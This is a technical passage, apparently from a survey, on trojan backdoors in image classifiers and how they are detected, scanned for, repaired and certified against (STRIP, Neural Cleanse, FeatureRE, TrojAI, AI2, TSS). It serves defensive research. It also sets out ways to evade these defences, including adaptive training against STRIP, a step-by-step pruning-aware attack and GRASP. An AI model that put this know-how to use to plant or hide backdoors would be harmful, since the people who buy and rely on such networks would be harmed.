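Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how uncertain the network is about each blend. If the network classifies four blends as "5", "3", "0" and "7" with complete certainty, H is zero, just as it would be for four identical predictions. STRIP therefore depends on blends making the network uncertain. Averaging the scores over all blends before computing the entropy would give 2 bits in this example, distinguishing these varied predictions from the identical ones a trigger produces.

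Digits were the hardest case, probably because ordinary images had an average entropy of only about 0.19 bits on MNIST, compared with 0.97 to 1.11 bits on CIFAR-10. This leaves less room to set a threshold below the entropy of ordinary images.

The user sets the threshold using only ordinary images, assuming that their entropies follow a normal distribution. For one CIFAR-10 network, the mean entropy was 0.97 and the standard deviation was 0.30. The lowest 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is about 0.27.

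STRIP was tested on 2,000 stamped images for each of five combinations of trigger and data. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught every stamped image in four of them. In the fifth, a white square on digits, it missed 1.85 per cent, although the paper's text reports a miss rate below 1 per cent for all five. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, STRIP would raise about ten false alarms for each true one, far fewer than NIC would on ImageNet.

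Gao and colleagues also detected the Hello Kitty cartoon without error when it was laid over the entire picture at 70 per cent transparency. With a small trigger at 90 per cent transparency, STRIP missed 0.1 per cent of stamped images. On traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough and took 6.1 milliseconds, while the network took 4.6 milliseconds to classify an image.

#### Triggers that evade STRIP

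A trigger can be designed to work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to classify stamped pictures of seven kinds of object as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2 per cent of pictures from these classes, but on only 19.7 per cent of ships and 12.4 per cent of trucks. Blending can hide the original object, which stops the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues found that stamped and ordinary images had different entropies, but a user who has no stamped images can't set a suitable threshold. They list class-specific triggers as an unsolved problem.

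An attacker can also train the network to give uncertain answers for blends. Gao and colleagues tested this adaptive attack by blending stamped pictures with ordinary ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. The trigger still worked on 99.95 per cent of unblended images, and stamped and ordinary images had similar entropies. However, the entropies of ordinary images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A user who examines the distribution of entropies would notice this and reject the network.

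*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) evades STRIP by adding terms to the training objective that keep the entropies of both stamped and ordinary images close to those of the original network. Neither STRIP's threshold nor inspection of the entropy distribution then reveals the trojan. The attack success rate fell from 99.97 to 95.16 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 99.12 to 97.36 per cent.

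*Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another failure, in which STRIP flagged none of 20 stamped images. Their entropies were distributed much like those of the same images without the trigger. The sample is small and comes from a single class, but it is enough to show that STRIP misses most such images. If STRIP caught more than 14 per cent of them, the probability of it missing all 20 would be below 5 per cent.

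#### Which changes fit the assumptions

Neither SentiNet nor STRIP suits the other content-based changes. The table follows from their assumptions and from the results above.

| Change | SentiNet | STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Small opaque stamp that works on any picture | Suitable | Suitable |
| Pattern over the whole picture | Unsuitable, since there is no small region | Suitable if the pattern survives blending |
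| Stamp that works only on some classes | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Rectangle with contents computed for one picture | Unreliable, since it may not affect other pictures | Unreliable, since blending may cancel its effect |
| Dirt | Unsuitable, since the specks are scattered | Unsuitable |
| Lighting | Unsuitable, since there is no region | Unsuitable |

A darkened picture that fools the network usually stops fooling it when the tester blends the picture with others. The network's predictions on the blends then have entropy as high as they would for an ordinary picture, so STRIP accepts the darkened one. A vendor's claim that a camera system uses STRIP is therefore not evidence that the system is protected against dusk or mud.

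### Adversarial-example detectors applied to triggers

Detectors that use activations don't need a trigger to be small or to work on every image. In *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied four detectors designed for adversarial examples to trojaned networks. They assumed full access to the network and used 1,000 ordinary images.

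- Model mutation adds random noise to the network's weights and counts how often the answer changes over 100 noisy copies.
- The activation-space method predicts a class from each layer and looks for unusual switches between layers, much like NIC's provenance invariants.
- Kernel density estimation measures how close the last hidden layer's activations are to those of ordinary images with the same predicted class.
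- LID uses the formula given earlier on several of the last layers.

Model mutation detects norm-bounded adversarial examples by adding a little noise to the network's weights and flagging images whose labels change, because these examples usually lie close to the boundary between two classes. Jin and colleagues had to reverse this rule for stamped images, which lie far from the boundary. With enough noise, the labels of most ordinary images change while those of stamped images stay the same, so the reversed rule flags images whose labels don't change.

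The results are AUC values. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random stamped image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | Digits, white square | Traffic signs, white square | Faces, coloured square | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Activation space | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
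| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LID | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The watermark was the hardest trigger to detect for three of the four methods, which Jin and colleagues attribute to its spread over the whole image. The activation-space method worked well on every trigger. This result, from a different research team using different networks, supports the idea behind NIC's provenance invariants.

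A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose a detector scores 4 per cent of ordinary images as more suspicious than every stamped image, and scores the rest as less suspicious than any stamped image. Its AUC is 0.96, but any threshold low enough to catch a stamped image also flags at least 4 per cent of ordinary images. If one image in 1,000 is stamped, that is about 40 false alarms for each true one.

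Feature squeezing failed here because smoothing the image left the square intact and the network's scores barely changed. It caught 67 to 82 per cent of stamped images in tests by Ma and colleagues, probably because their stamps had finely computed colours, which squeezing partly spoils, whereas a solid white square has no fine detail to lose.

Jin and colleagues also tried a trojan that generates a different trigger for each picture, which breaks SentiNet and STRIP's assumption that the trigger stays the same. LID detected this trojan with an AUC of 1.00 on digits, 0.99 on traffic signs and 0.90 on faces. Its results on digits and signs were similar for another attack, which used a hidden trigger in the training data. The result for that attack on faces means little because the trojaned network's accuracy on clean images was 36 per cent, too low for anyone to install it.

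On the hardware tested, all four detectors were too slow to check every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. On the face networks, classifying one image took 7 to 8 milliseconds, but checking it took about 40 milliseconds with kernel density, 50 with activation space, 200 with LID and more than 430 with model mutation. Jin and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, so their results, like NIC's 100 per cent, apply to attackers who don't know that a detector is present.

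## Inspecting a network for a hidden trigger

A run-time detector has to judge every image, but a buyer can also inspect the network once, before installing it. The buyer has the weights and perhaps a few clean images of each class, but has no images containing the trigger and doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target class. Most scanners therefore try to compute a trigger from the network itself, a method called trigger inversion.

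### Neural Cleanse

In a trojaned network, a small change is enough to send images of every class to the attacker's target, because the attacker trained the network to respond to one. Sending every image to any other class usually takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse, the scanner that Wang and colleagues designed, uses this difference. It treats each class t in turn as the possible target and follows the gradient to the mask m and pattern d that minimise

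mean over clean images x of ℓ(t, f((1 − m) x + m d)) + λ |m|

Here f is the network, the expression inside it is the stamp formula given earlier, and ℓ is a loss that is low when the network outputs t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values over all pixels, so an opaque stamp of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16 and a half-transparent one has size 8. The weight λ sets how much the mask's size matters relative to the loss. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the stamp makes the network output t on more than 99 per cent of the clean images.

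After searching every class, the scanner checks whether any mask is unusually small. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A single extreme value would inflate a standard deviation but barely changes the MAD. Each class gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

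Suppose a network has seven classes, and the search returns masks of size 12, 52, 56, 60, 63, 66 and 74. The median is 60, and the distances from it are 48, 8, 4, 0, 3, 6 and 14. The median of these distances is 6, so the denominator is 8.9. The mask of size 12 has an index of 5.4, so the scanner flags its class. The mask of size 52 has an index of 0.9.

Wang and colleagues scanned four networks they had trojaned themselves, by training on data stamped with a small white square, and two face-recognition networks from Liu and colleagues' Trojan attack. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. The two face-recognition networks came from the same clean original, so there were only five clean networks. Five scans without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45 per cent.

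The scan identified the target less precisely. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 classes beyond the threshold by chance, although the clean version of this network had no classes beyond it. Wang and colleagues consider the extra flags harmless because repairing those classes as well reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

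The recovered trigger can differ from the attacker's. For the white squares, it appeared in the right place but was somewhat smaller, with a mask size of 12 instead of 16 on digits. For the two networks from the Trojan attack, it looked different and appeared elsewhere in the picture, with mask sizes of 311 and 574 instead of about 3,500. The search finds the smallest change that sets off the trojan, which is enough to detect it but can mislead someone who later tries to remove it.

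Searching one class took 14.6 seconds in the network with 1,283 people, so searching all of them took 5.2 hours. Scanning the larger face-recognition networks in full could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison.

### Triggers that escape the size penalty

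If the attacker in the seven-class example uses a larger trigger, the smallest mask may have size 45 instead of 12. Its index is then 1.7, and the scanner misses the trigger. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic-sign images of 32 × 32 pixels, the index fell below the threshold once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or 19 per cent of the picture. The limit was 18 per cent for digits and 39 per cent for the 1,283 faces. With more classes, the masks for untampered classes tend to be larger, so the scanner can still detect a larger trigger.

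A faint pattern can escape detection for the same reason. If it covers a whole 32 × 32 picture with a mask value of 0.2, its size is 205, slightly more than the 196 of an opaque 14 × 14 square. The scanner can still find the trojan if some smaller change also sets it off. The published tests enlarged only opaque squares, so they don't show how often that happens.

A colour filter doesn't fit the formula because the formula mixes in a fixed colour with the same opacity for all three channels. The search can only approximate the filter with a mask that covers much of the picture, and the penalty makes such a mask look harmless.

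The search can miss class-specific triggers because its objective requires the stamp to work on images of every class. A trigger that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs scores badly. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and this found the one such trojan they planted in a digit network. For a network that classifies 43 traffic signs, searching every pair takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. For one that recognizes 1,283 people, it would take about 278 days, assuming the same time per search.

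An attacker can also infect so many classes that small masks no longer stand out. If four of the seven masks in the example had sizes 12, 14, 15 and 16, the median would be 16 and the scanner would flag none of them. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were infected. The search still recovered the correct triggers, so a person could have noticed them by looking at the patterns.

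### Searching among the neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a scanner from 2019, starts with neurons instead of pixels. It runs a clean image through the network, sets one inner neuron to a series of artificial values and records how the class scores change. If a high value pushes the same class to the top for nearly every image, ABS flags the neuron as suspicious. It then computes a change to the image that produces this value in the neuron and tests that change on other images. The change can be a stamp or a filter, so the trigger doesn't have to be small. But because ABS stimulates neurons one at a time, it can miss a trojan that depends on several neurons together.

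DeepInspect, also from 2019, does not need clean images. It reconstructs substitute images from the network, much as Liu and colleagues did for their attack, and trains a generator to produce a trigger for each class. It then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small, so it relies on the same assumption that causes trouble for Neural Cleanse.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, drop the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Their scanner, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer into a part A, which turns an image into features, and a part B, which turns features into an answer. They found that stamped images give a few features nearly the same values, whatever else is in the picture. FeatureRE therefore applies the stamp formula to the features:

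minimise ℓ(t, B((1 − m) a + m v))

Here a holds the features of a clean image, m selects the features that belong to the trojan, and v holds their values. To ensure that a real image could produce these values, the scanner trains a small network F that alters clean images, and sets v to the average of A(F(x)) over those images. It reports a trojan if the recovered feature values produce the target answer on more than 80 per cent of images.

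Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with older scanners on 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of trigger, using ten clean images per class. The comparison included K-Arm, a faster method derived from Neural Cleanse that concentrates on the classes where the search is making the most progress.

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stamp | 18 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
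| Colour filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Slight warping of the whole picture | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Different pattern for each picture | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| False alarms among 20 clean networks | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every scanner finds fixed stamps, so a vendor who reports only tests on fixed stamps has left out the difficult cases. Across the study's six combinations of trigger and data, FeatureRE classified 93 per cent of networks correctly. It also found all ten networks trojaned with the faint stripes used by Barni and colleagues. The samples are small, and 18 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true detection rate between 68 and 99 per cent.

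FeatureRE still has size limits, but different ones. The altered picture must stay close to the original, and the trojan may use at most 5 per cent of the features. When Wang, Mei and colleagues loosened the limit on the picture, the scanner found all 20 networks whose trigger pattern differed for each picture, but raised three false alarms instead of one.

They also tested an adaptive attack, which trains the network to mix the trojan's features with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell to 65 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give if half the networks were clean. The attack still succeeded on 93.7 per cent of stamped images, but the network's accuracy on clean images was 87.4 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for a network with an ordinary stamp trojan. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect from such a network might notice the loss.

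Sikka and colleagues look for a trojan without reconstructing its trigger. For each clean image, they compute how much every neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to classes other than the predicted one. They suspect neurons that contribute strongly to the same wrong class on many images. The scanner raises these neurons' outputs step by step and records how fast accuracy falls. It falls faster in a trojaned network. A classifier trained on known clean and trojaned networks then labels the network as clean or trojaned. Sikka and colleagues report a gain of 10 per cent over earlier methods on collections of more than 1,000 networks, which include filter triggers.

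### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of such scanners is TrojAI, the contest mentioned earlier. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, called for proposals in May 2019, and the US standards institute NIST ran much of the testing. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 networks for images, text, games and computer security, about half of them trojaned.

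In each round, NIST published some of the networks for training and kept others hidden for testing. Teams submitted finished programs that NIST ran offline on its own computers, so the teams could not examine the hidden networks by hand. NIST used another hidden set to check whether a team had tuned its program to the test set by submitting repeatedly.

For the early image rounds, the testers placed traffic signs in front of street photographs. The triggers were coloured polygons or filters over the whole picture, and one network could contain up to four. Some worked only on one class, in one place or in one colour. To create these restricted triggers, the testers also put polygons on other classes during training and kept the correct labels.

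NIST first ranked the scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. In August 2020, one team's scanner had a cross-entropy of 6.19, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always answering "50 per cent likely". But it still ranked trojaned networks above clean ones better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. Teams spent much time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection, so the programme switched to AUC. The table gives the scores that Reese and colleagues list for the trigger-inversion teams.

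| Round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.71 to 0.91 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 |

The best image scores hardly changed over the first four rounds, although NIST meant each round to be harder than the last. Scanners for object detection also had to be fast, with a limit of ten minutes per network. The trigger may affect any object in the picture, and scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN, which drops unpromising objects early in the search, took a few hundred seconds.

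False alarms were a persistent problem because some clean networks have weaknesses that look like trojans. A small patch may change a clean network's prediction from one class to another because the network relies on a feature that distinguishes them. A filter called Ex-Ray compares the features that a recovered trigger changes with those that separate the two classes in clean images. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 per cent and of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent.

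#### Unfamiliar triggers

These scores are weak evidence of how well a scanner detects triggers it has not encountered before, because the training and test networks in each round came from the same collection. NIST warns on its leaderboard page that results apply only to the data set used and don't indicate a detector's general quality. The comparison by Wang, Mei and colleagues is more informative. In it, K-Arm, which came from one of the strongest TrojAI teams, found all the stamp trojans and none of the filter trojans with its published settings.

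A scanner's results also depend on how varied the networks are. Reese and colleagues note that the August 2022 object-detection round used only two network designs and one data set, which favoured scanners that learn from example networks. In the more varied round of February 2023, ODSCAN came first with an AUC of 0.926, far ahead of the next best solution. The programme later published fewer training networks, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned example, to encourage methods that don't depend on examples.

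The final report also compares trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running any images through the network. Weight analysis is faster but works best on small networks for which the inspector has reference networks. It is much easier when the suspect network is a further-trained version of a public one, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. A buyer should therefore ask which public network a product started from.

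Attackers can adapt to trigger inversion as well. GRASP, an attack developed within the programme, alters how the network's output responds to small changes in a stamped image, which defeats scanners that use gradients to search for triggers. The final report still describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the contest, but only for triggers that are consistent and small in the features they change.

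### What a negative scan shows

A negative scan means one program, with the settings and clean images it was given, found no trigger of the kind it searches for. The scanner's detection rate for each kind of trigger determines how much this should reassure a buyer. Suppose one network in 100 contains a filter trojan. Using the rates in the comparison above, we can calculate that the probability of a filter trojan falls to about 0.1 per cent if FeatureRE finds nothing. If K-Arm finds nothing, the probability stays at 1 per cent, because K-Arm missed every filter trojan in that test.

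A positive scan isn't proof of a trojan either. With the same rates, FeatureRE would flag about six networks in 100, and only 15 per cent of those flagged would contain one. The inspector should stamp the recovered trigger on images the scanner hasn't used and check whether a clean network of the same design also responds to it.

A tester who plants triggers to measure a scanner's detection rate should include a faint pattern, a filter and a class-specific trigger as well as a small stamp. Even a very good scan doesn't rule out adversarial patches.

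### Repairing a trojaned network

A buyer who can't replace a suspect network can try to repair it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) targets neurons that stay inactive on clean images, such as those that responded only to the sticker in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks. The defender runs clean images through the network, switches off the least active neurons in a late layer until accuracy begins to fall, and then trains the remaining neurons a little further on clean images. In the best cases, the attack success rate fell to zero while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.4 per cent.

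The same paper describes a pruning-aware attack that defeats pruning alone:

1. Train a clean network and remove its silent neurons.
2. Train the smaller network on stamped images, so that the neurons needed for ordinary images also carry the trojan.
3. Put the removed neurons back, with settings that keep them silent.

The defender then switches off the decoy neurons and leaves the trojan untouched. The additional training on clean images is meant to counter this by changing the neurons that now both classify clean images and respond to the trigger. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning rapidly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign network.

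One repair is to switch off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. In a traffic-sign network, removing 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points. In one of the Trojan attack's face-recognition networks, this reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1 per cent, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had largely worked.

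Retraining the network was a more reliable way to remove the trojan. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a set of training images, kept the correct labels and trained for one epoch. For comparison, they trained on clean images only. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger.

| Network | Before | Trained with the recovered trigger | Trained on clean images only |
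|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Trojan attack, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Trojan attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on clean images alone removed most of the trojan only in the last two networks, where the attacker had retrained a finished network instead of poisoning its original training data. The repair used a tenth of the original training images (all of them for the 65 faces), which a buyer may not have.

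FeatureRE repairs a network by reversing the sign of the features that it has linked to the trojan, and needs only ten clean images per class to do so. Averaged over five tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 96.8 to 0.3 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. SEAM, a method from the TrojAI programme, works without knowledge of the trigger. It trains the network on clean images with random labels until the network loses both its normal skill and the trojan, then restores the normal skill with a small set of correctly labelled images.

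TrojAI scores repairs by fidelity, which is the share of attack success removed multiplied by the share of accuracy kept. If a repair reduces attack success from 100 to 10 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or 0.85. In the 2024 image round, simple weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. It also reduced accuracy to 51 per cent in networks that had never contained a trojan, so repairing every purchased network as a precaution can do more harm than good. Reese and colleagues regard removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

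*ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020) retrains the network on restyled images. A style-transfer program redraws each clean picture with the colours and textures of other pictures, while its shapes and label stay the same. The network learns to rely on shapes and ignore the textures that a trigger may depend on. The paper reports attack success rates below 1 per cent for traffic signs and faces, with no loss of accuracy. A trigger with a distinctive shape, such as a pair of sunglasses, might survive this training better than a coloured square, so a tester should try both.

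## Training for and proving resistance to lighting and occlusion

Retraining can also make an untampered network more resistant to visible changes. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks each picture using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked picture correctly. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

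mean over training images x of [ max over x' in S(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x'), y) ]

where S(x) is the permitted set, y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss. Pei and colleagues' retraining, which improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, used 100 images generated beforehand. Adversarial training generates new images as the weights change, so the network can't get by with learning one fixed collection of attacks.

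### Training against rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, applied this method to occlusion. In their rectangular occlusion attack, the rectangle has a fixed size, and the attacker chooses its position and contents. Computing the worst contents for every position would take too long, so they split the search into two steps:

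1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the picture and keep the position with the highest loss.
2. Fill the rectangle at that position using PGD, changing only the pixels inside it.

A faster version ranks the positions by the sum of the squared gradients inside the rectangle, then tries the grey rectangle only at the 10 or 30 highest-ranked positions. According to *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), the rectangle attack lowered an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.1 to 32.9 per cent.

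Splitting the search can miss the most damaging position, because the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for a computed pattern. On an evenly mid-grey picture, for example, the grey rectangle changes nothing, so the first step can't distinguish between positions. A network trained against this attack may therefore still fail against a rectangle in another position.

Wu and colleagues tested the trained networks on attacks that differed from the training rectangles. In one test, they digitally added stickers to 40 stop signs, using Eykholt and colleagues' layout, and computed the stickers' colours in up to 1,000 steps. They compared their method with two defences against norm-bounded noise. One was adversarial training with L-infinity changes of up to 16/255. The other was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common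 answer.

| Defence | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Norm-bounded adversarial training | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Occlusion training, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Occlusion training, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |

The norm-bounded training did work against the noise it was meant for. Under L-infinity noise of 8 steps, the network trained this way classified 87 per cent of signs correctly, compared with 25 per cent for the undefended network. Its poor result with stickers therefore comes from the mismatch between the changes permitted in training and those permitted in the sticker attack, as Wu and colleagues also conclude.

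Occlusion training with the full search raised the network's error rate on ordinary signs from 1.3 to 7.5 per cent. The faster search protects somewhat less against stickers but keeps more of the accuracy on ordinary signs, which may suit a system that is rarely attacked.

The figure of 90.5 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from only 40 signs. A score of 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between 76 and 97 per cent. Wu and colleagues also chose the best settings by their results on the same 40 signs. Across all 16 combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of PGD steps, accuracy with stickers ranged from 71 to 90.5 per cent. Even the lowest was above the 62.5 per cent for randomised smoothing, so the advantage of occlusion training doesn't depend on which of these settings is chosen.

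The second test used adversarial patches on a network that recognises ten people. The training rectangles covered about 10 per cent of the picture, and the test patches covered up to 25 per cent.

| Patch area | No defence | Norm-bounded training | Occlusion training, 100 × 50 | Occlusion training, 70 × 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
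| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Against small patches, norm-bounded training was worse than no defence. Occlusion training did not reduce clean accuracy here, and it still protected the network against patches 1.5 times the size of the training rectangles, but this protection collapsed at a patch size of 25 per cent. A tester should therefore include patches well above the size used in training, to find the size at which the defence fails.

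All these attacks were digital, and a better search might find errors that these missed. Only a proof can rule that out.

### Proving resistance to brightening

A certificate is a proof that no change in a specified set alters the network's answer for a given image. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that finds such proofs by analyzing a whole set of images at once. For each layer, it computes a region that contains every output those images could produce. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final region, the program has proved that the network classifies every image in the set correctly.

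The shape of these regions determines how much the program can prove. Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.5 and 0.3 with weights 1 and −2, and a lighting change adds the same amount b, between 0 and 0.2, to both inputs. An analysis that treats the pixels separately lets the first input range from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. The weighted sum can then range from 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 to 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, so the neuron might be active.

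But a sum of 0.1 requires one pixel to brighten by 0.2 while the other stays the same, which a uniform lighting change can't do. Keeping track of the shared shift gives

(0.5 + b) − 2(0.3 + b) = −0.1 − b

which lies between −0.3 and −0.1. The sum is always negative, so the neuron is inactive at every permitted brightness.

AI2 can do either kind of analysis. With boxes, it stores a separate range for each value. With zonotopes, it writes each value as a constant plus multiples of unknowns, such as b, that several values can share. Weighted sums preserve this form exactly, but ReLU doesn't if a neuron's sum can be either positive or negative. AI2 then encloses the result in a larger region, which includes values that no permitted image produces. If these extra values build up over the layers, the proof can fail even though the network is right about every permitted image.

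#### What AI2 proved about lighting

Gehr and colleagues took the idea for their lighting test from DeepXplore, but their permitted set isn't a uniform shift:

S = { x' : for every pixel i, either x'_i = x_i, or 1 − δ ≤ x_i ≤ x'_i ≤ 1 }

Only pixels that already have a value of at least 1 − δ may brighten, and each may do so independently. If δ = 0.2 and a picture has pixels of 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the first must stay at 0.6, the second can take any value from 0.85 to 1, and the third any value from 0.9 to 1. Adding 0.05 to all three is not allowed because it changes the first pixel.

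Gehr and colleagues call their property stronger than the one in DeepXplore because each pixel brightens independently, but only the bright pixels do so. On a handwritten digit, the black background stays black, and no pixel gets darker. The largest δ they tested was 0.085, so no pixel changed by more than about 22 of the 255 brightness steps. A network certified for this property could still fail when the whole picture becomes slightly brighter.

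The tests used ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six values of δ, giving 60 cases per data set. For a fully connected digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved robustness in 11 of the 60 cases and zonotopes in 43. For a convolutional digit network, zonotopes proved robustness in 80 per cent of the cases at δ = 0.025 and at δ = 0.045, where boxes proved none. The analysis took up to 1.5 minutes on this network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

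AI2 can also analyse a uniform brightness shift, because the images x + b, with the same b for every pixel, form a straight line as long as no pixel reaches 0 or 1. Gehr and colleagues analysed lines in the direction of an FGSM attack instead. For a digit classifier, the average distance they could prove safe was 0.026 before adversarial training with a multi-step attack and 0.209 after it. So adversarial training can also make a network easier to certify.

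The brightness grid described earlier, though, already gives a proof for a uniform shift. Programs like AI2 are more useful when there are too many combinations to try, as when a shadow changes the brightness of some parts of a picture independently of others.

### Averaging over random lighting

AI2's regions grow too loose for large networks and large changes. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies a smoothed version of the network instead of following these regions through the layers. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of each picture and shifts the brightness of each copy by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. It then averages the network's class scores over the copies and outputs the class with the highest average.

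If an attacker first brightens the picture by b, each copy's total shift is b plus a random amount. The shifts then follow the same bell curve, moved sideways by b. When b is small compared with τ, the two curves mostly overlap, which limits how much the average scores can change. The answer stays the same if

|b| < (τ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's average score, p_B is an upper bound on every other class's average score, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If τ is 0.3, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.49 when p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, but only up to 0.38 when p_A = 0.90 and p_B = 0.10.

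To handle changes in contrast, the classifier also multiplies every pixel by a random factor. This factor scales the brightness shift too, so the formula needs a correction. The table compares the accuracy of undefended networks with the certified accuracy of smoothed ones. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and that have a certificate for the whole permitted range.

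| Pictures | Permitted change | Undefended, unaltered | Undefended, attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness ±50% | 98.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±40% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±40% | 74.4% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| MNIST | Brightness and contrast ±50% | 98.6% | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 88.6% | 9.6% | 82.4% |
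| ImageNet | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

An earlier method that computes ranges, as AI2 does with boxes, certified none of the digits or CIFAR-10 pictures when brightness and contrast could each change by 30 per cent. The improvement on digits is small because the undefended network was already hard to fool. On ImageNet, the strongest brightness attack reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 70.4 per cent, only 0.4 percentage points above the certified accuracy of 70.0 per cent.

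The rows for brightness and contrast matter more in practice because real light multiplies pixel values. The certified range of ±40 per cent covers both halving the light, which multiplies the stored values by about 0.73 (as noted earlier), and doubling it, which multiplies them by about 1.37. It does not cover the noise and motion blur that often come with dim light.

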